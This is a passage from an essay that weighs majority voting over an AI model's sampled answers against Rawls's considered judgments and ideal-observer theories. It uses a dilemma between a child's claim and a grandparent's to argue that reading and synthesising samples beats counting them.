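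Voting doesn't correct for hasty answers, however, because drawing more samples doesn't add reasoning to any of them. If each sample is a single word, the majority is still a snap answer, only a more predictable one. Longer reasoning is a more direct remedy, though nobody could say whether it improved the verdicts it changed in Madur's study.

Rawls set out more detailed requirements in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The table compares some of them with what a vote does.

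| Requirement | What a vote over samples does |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to fear or gain from the verdict | Nothing |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts | Nothing beyond outvoting occasional oversights |
| Everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side | Nothing |
| The judge feels certain | Makes the verdict look firmer, without new reasons |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases, at different times | Measures one model's agreement with itself |

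The last requirement conflicts with majority voting. If competent judges decide a case one way on one day and the other way on the next, Rawls excludes all their verdicts, even the more common one, because disagreement among competent people makes it unreasonable to be confident in any of the answers. By that standard, a 7 to 3 split over the robot's dilemma is a reason to say the model has no considered judgment about it. Rawls also excludes hypothetical cases and prefers familiar ones that aren't especially difficult. He wants to use considered judgments as data for finding general principles, which could then help with harder cases.

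The *Outline* is more useful for deciding whether to trust the judge. Rawls defined a competent judge by traits such as knowing the relevant facts, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and imagining other people's interests as if they were one's own. He left the judge's verdicts out of the definition to avoid arguing in a circle. Researchers could test a model for some of these traits without an answer key, for example by adding an important fact to a dilemma and checking whether the verdict responds sensibly. Passing many such tests would be a better reason to trust a model's majority answer than any number of matching samples.

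Even considered judgments are only a starting point, because people can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well and still be confidently and badly wrong. In Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, a person compares their judgments with a wide range of principles and arguments and revises whichever seem weaker. Rawls left out hesitant judgments, but critics argue that these can be the ones worth developing. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is faintly drawn to equality. If that person discards their hesitant judgments before reflecting on them, they never properly consider the better view. A majority vote can likewise discard a model's minority answers before anyone considers whether they are better.

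### The ideal observer

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a much more demanding standard. He held that to call an action right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. An ideal observer is impartial, knows all the non-moral facts, and can vividly imagine how the action affects everyone. Firth accepted that any plausible description of this observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe quotes this passage in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* and objects that such a being is too remote from human life.

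A vote moves a model's judgment only a little way towards this standard. Suppose we could rate the child's claim against the grandparent's from 0 to 100, where ratings above 50 favour the child. An ideal observer would give 40, which favours the grandparent. The model has a bias towards youth that adds 20 points, so its samples vary around 60, with a standard deviation of 15. Averaging the ratings removes the variation but leaves the bias. The table shows how often the result favours the grandparent.

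| | One sample | Average of 25 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 20 points | 25% | Less than 0.1% |
| Bias reduced to 5 points | 63% | 95% |

With the larger bias, averaging almost eliminates the cases in which the model happened to agree with the ideal observer. Averaging becomes very useful once the bias is smaller. New facts or criticism from someone with a different outlook might reduce the bias, but more samples from the same prompt won't.

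Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) argues that the ideal observer is a standard of rightness, not a procedure that people have to follow. A well-informed, decent person can often predict what an ideal observer would approve of without being one, just as we can often predict how a bat will react without having its sonar. A defender of voting could fairly say that samples only need to predict this approval more often than not, but this is the competence condition again, and we still need evidence that the samples meet it.

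Kawall thinks that people approach the standard by gaining relevant knowledge and becoming aware of their biases. He endorses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's suggestion that dialogue with others is especially important, because people can't be trusted to find their own biases by thinking alone. Repeated sampling is like thinking alone, because every answer comes from the same model. Asking a relative who has sat up with the grandparent on a bad night is more likely to reveal what the model undervalues than drawing a hundredth sample.

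Ben-Moshe defends a more attainable observer, based on the impartial spectator in Adam Smith's moral philosophy. People learn to see themselves through others' eyes, discover that those others are sometimes misinformed or self-interested, and so imagine a spectator who is neither. At first this spectator may still share their society's prejudices. In a slaveholding society, the spectator might weigh interests fairly but count only those of free people. Including everyone an action affects takes a further step.

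This distinction is useful for models trained on a society's writing. A vote can filter out samples that apply familiar standards carelessly. But if the standards leave someone out, most samples may too, and the vote will discard the samples that include that person.

### Counting reasons or reading them

The strongest argument for drawing many samples is that they can include considerations that a single sample misses. Suppose the prompt mentions that the grandparent sleeps next to a steep staircase, and only one sample in ten connects this with the risk of a fall. A set of twenty samples then has an 88% chance of including the point at least once. More samples bring the user closer to being fully informed here, because they add something from the prompt or the model's training that most answers leave out.

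But this benefit comes from reading the samples, and counting them can lose it. If two of the twenty samples mention the stairs and favour the grandparent, while the other eighteen favour the child, the vote is 18 to 2 for the child, even though the two may have found the most important fact in the case. Important considerations sometimes come up more often, so the count can reflect their weight. But how often a model mentions a point also depends on the wording of the prompt and on what was common in training, so a decisive point may appear in only a few samples.

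One advantage of counting answers is that it filters out accidental mistakes. If a model invents a fact, such as a nurse who stays overnight, in 5% of its samples, a set of twenty has a 64% chance of including it at least once. A majority vote will usually exclude it, but a careless reader might base an answer on it. Someone who reads the samples therefore has to check each claim against the prompt and other evidence before giving it any weight.

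Unlike voting, synthesis can do this. A user can ask the model to list each distinct consideration in the samples once, check which ones the facts support, and judge the case again in light of them all. The user should be able to see the list as well as the new verdict, because the same model could give the stairs too little weight again. Listing each consideration once also stops a familiar point from winning just because many samples repeat it. Synthesis comes closer to Rawls's requirement that everyone concerned have a chance to state their side, especially if some samples set out the best case for the child and others the best case for the grandparent.

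Reading the samples still can't supply a fact that the prompt left out. If the prompt hadn't mentioned the stairs, someone who lives in the house could point them out.
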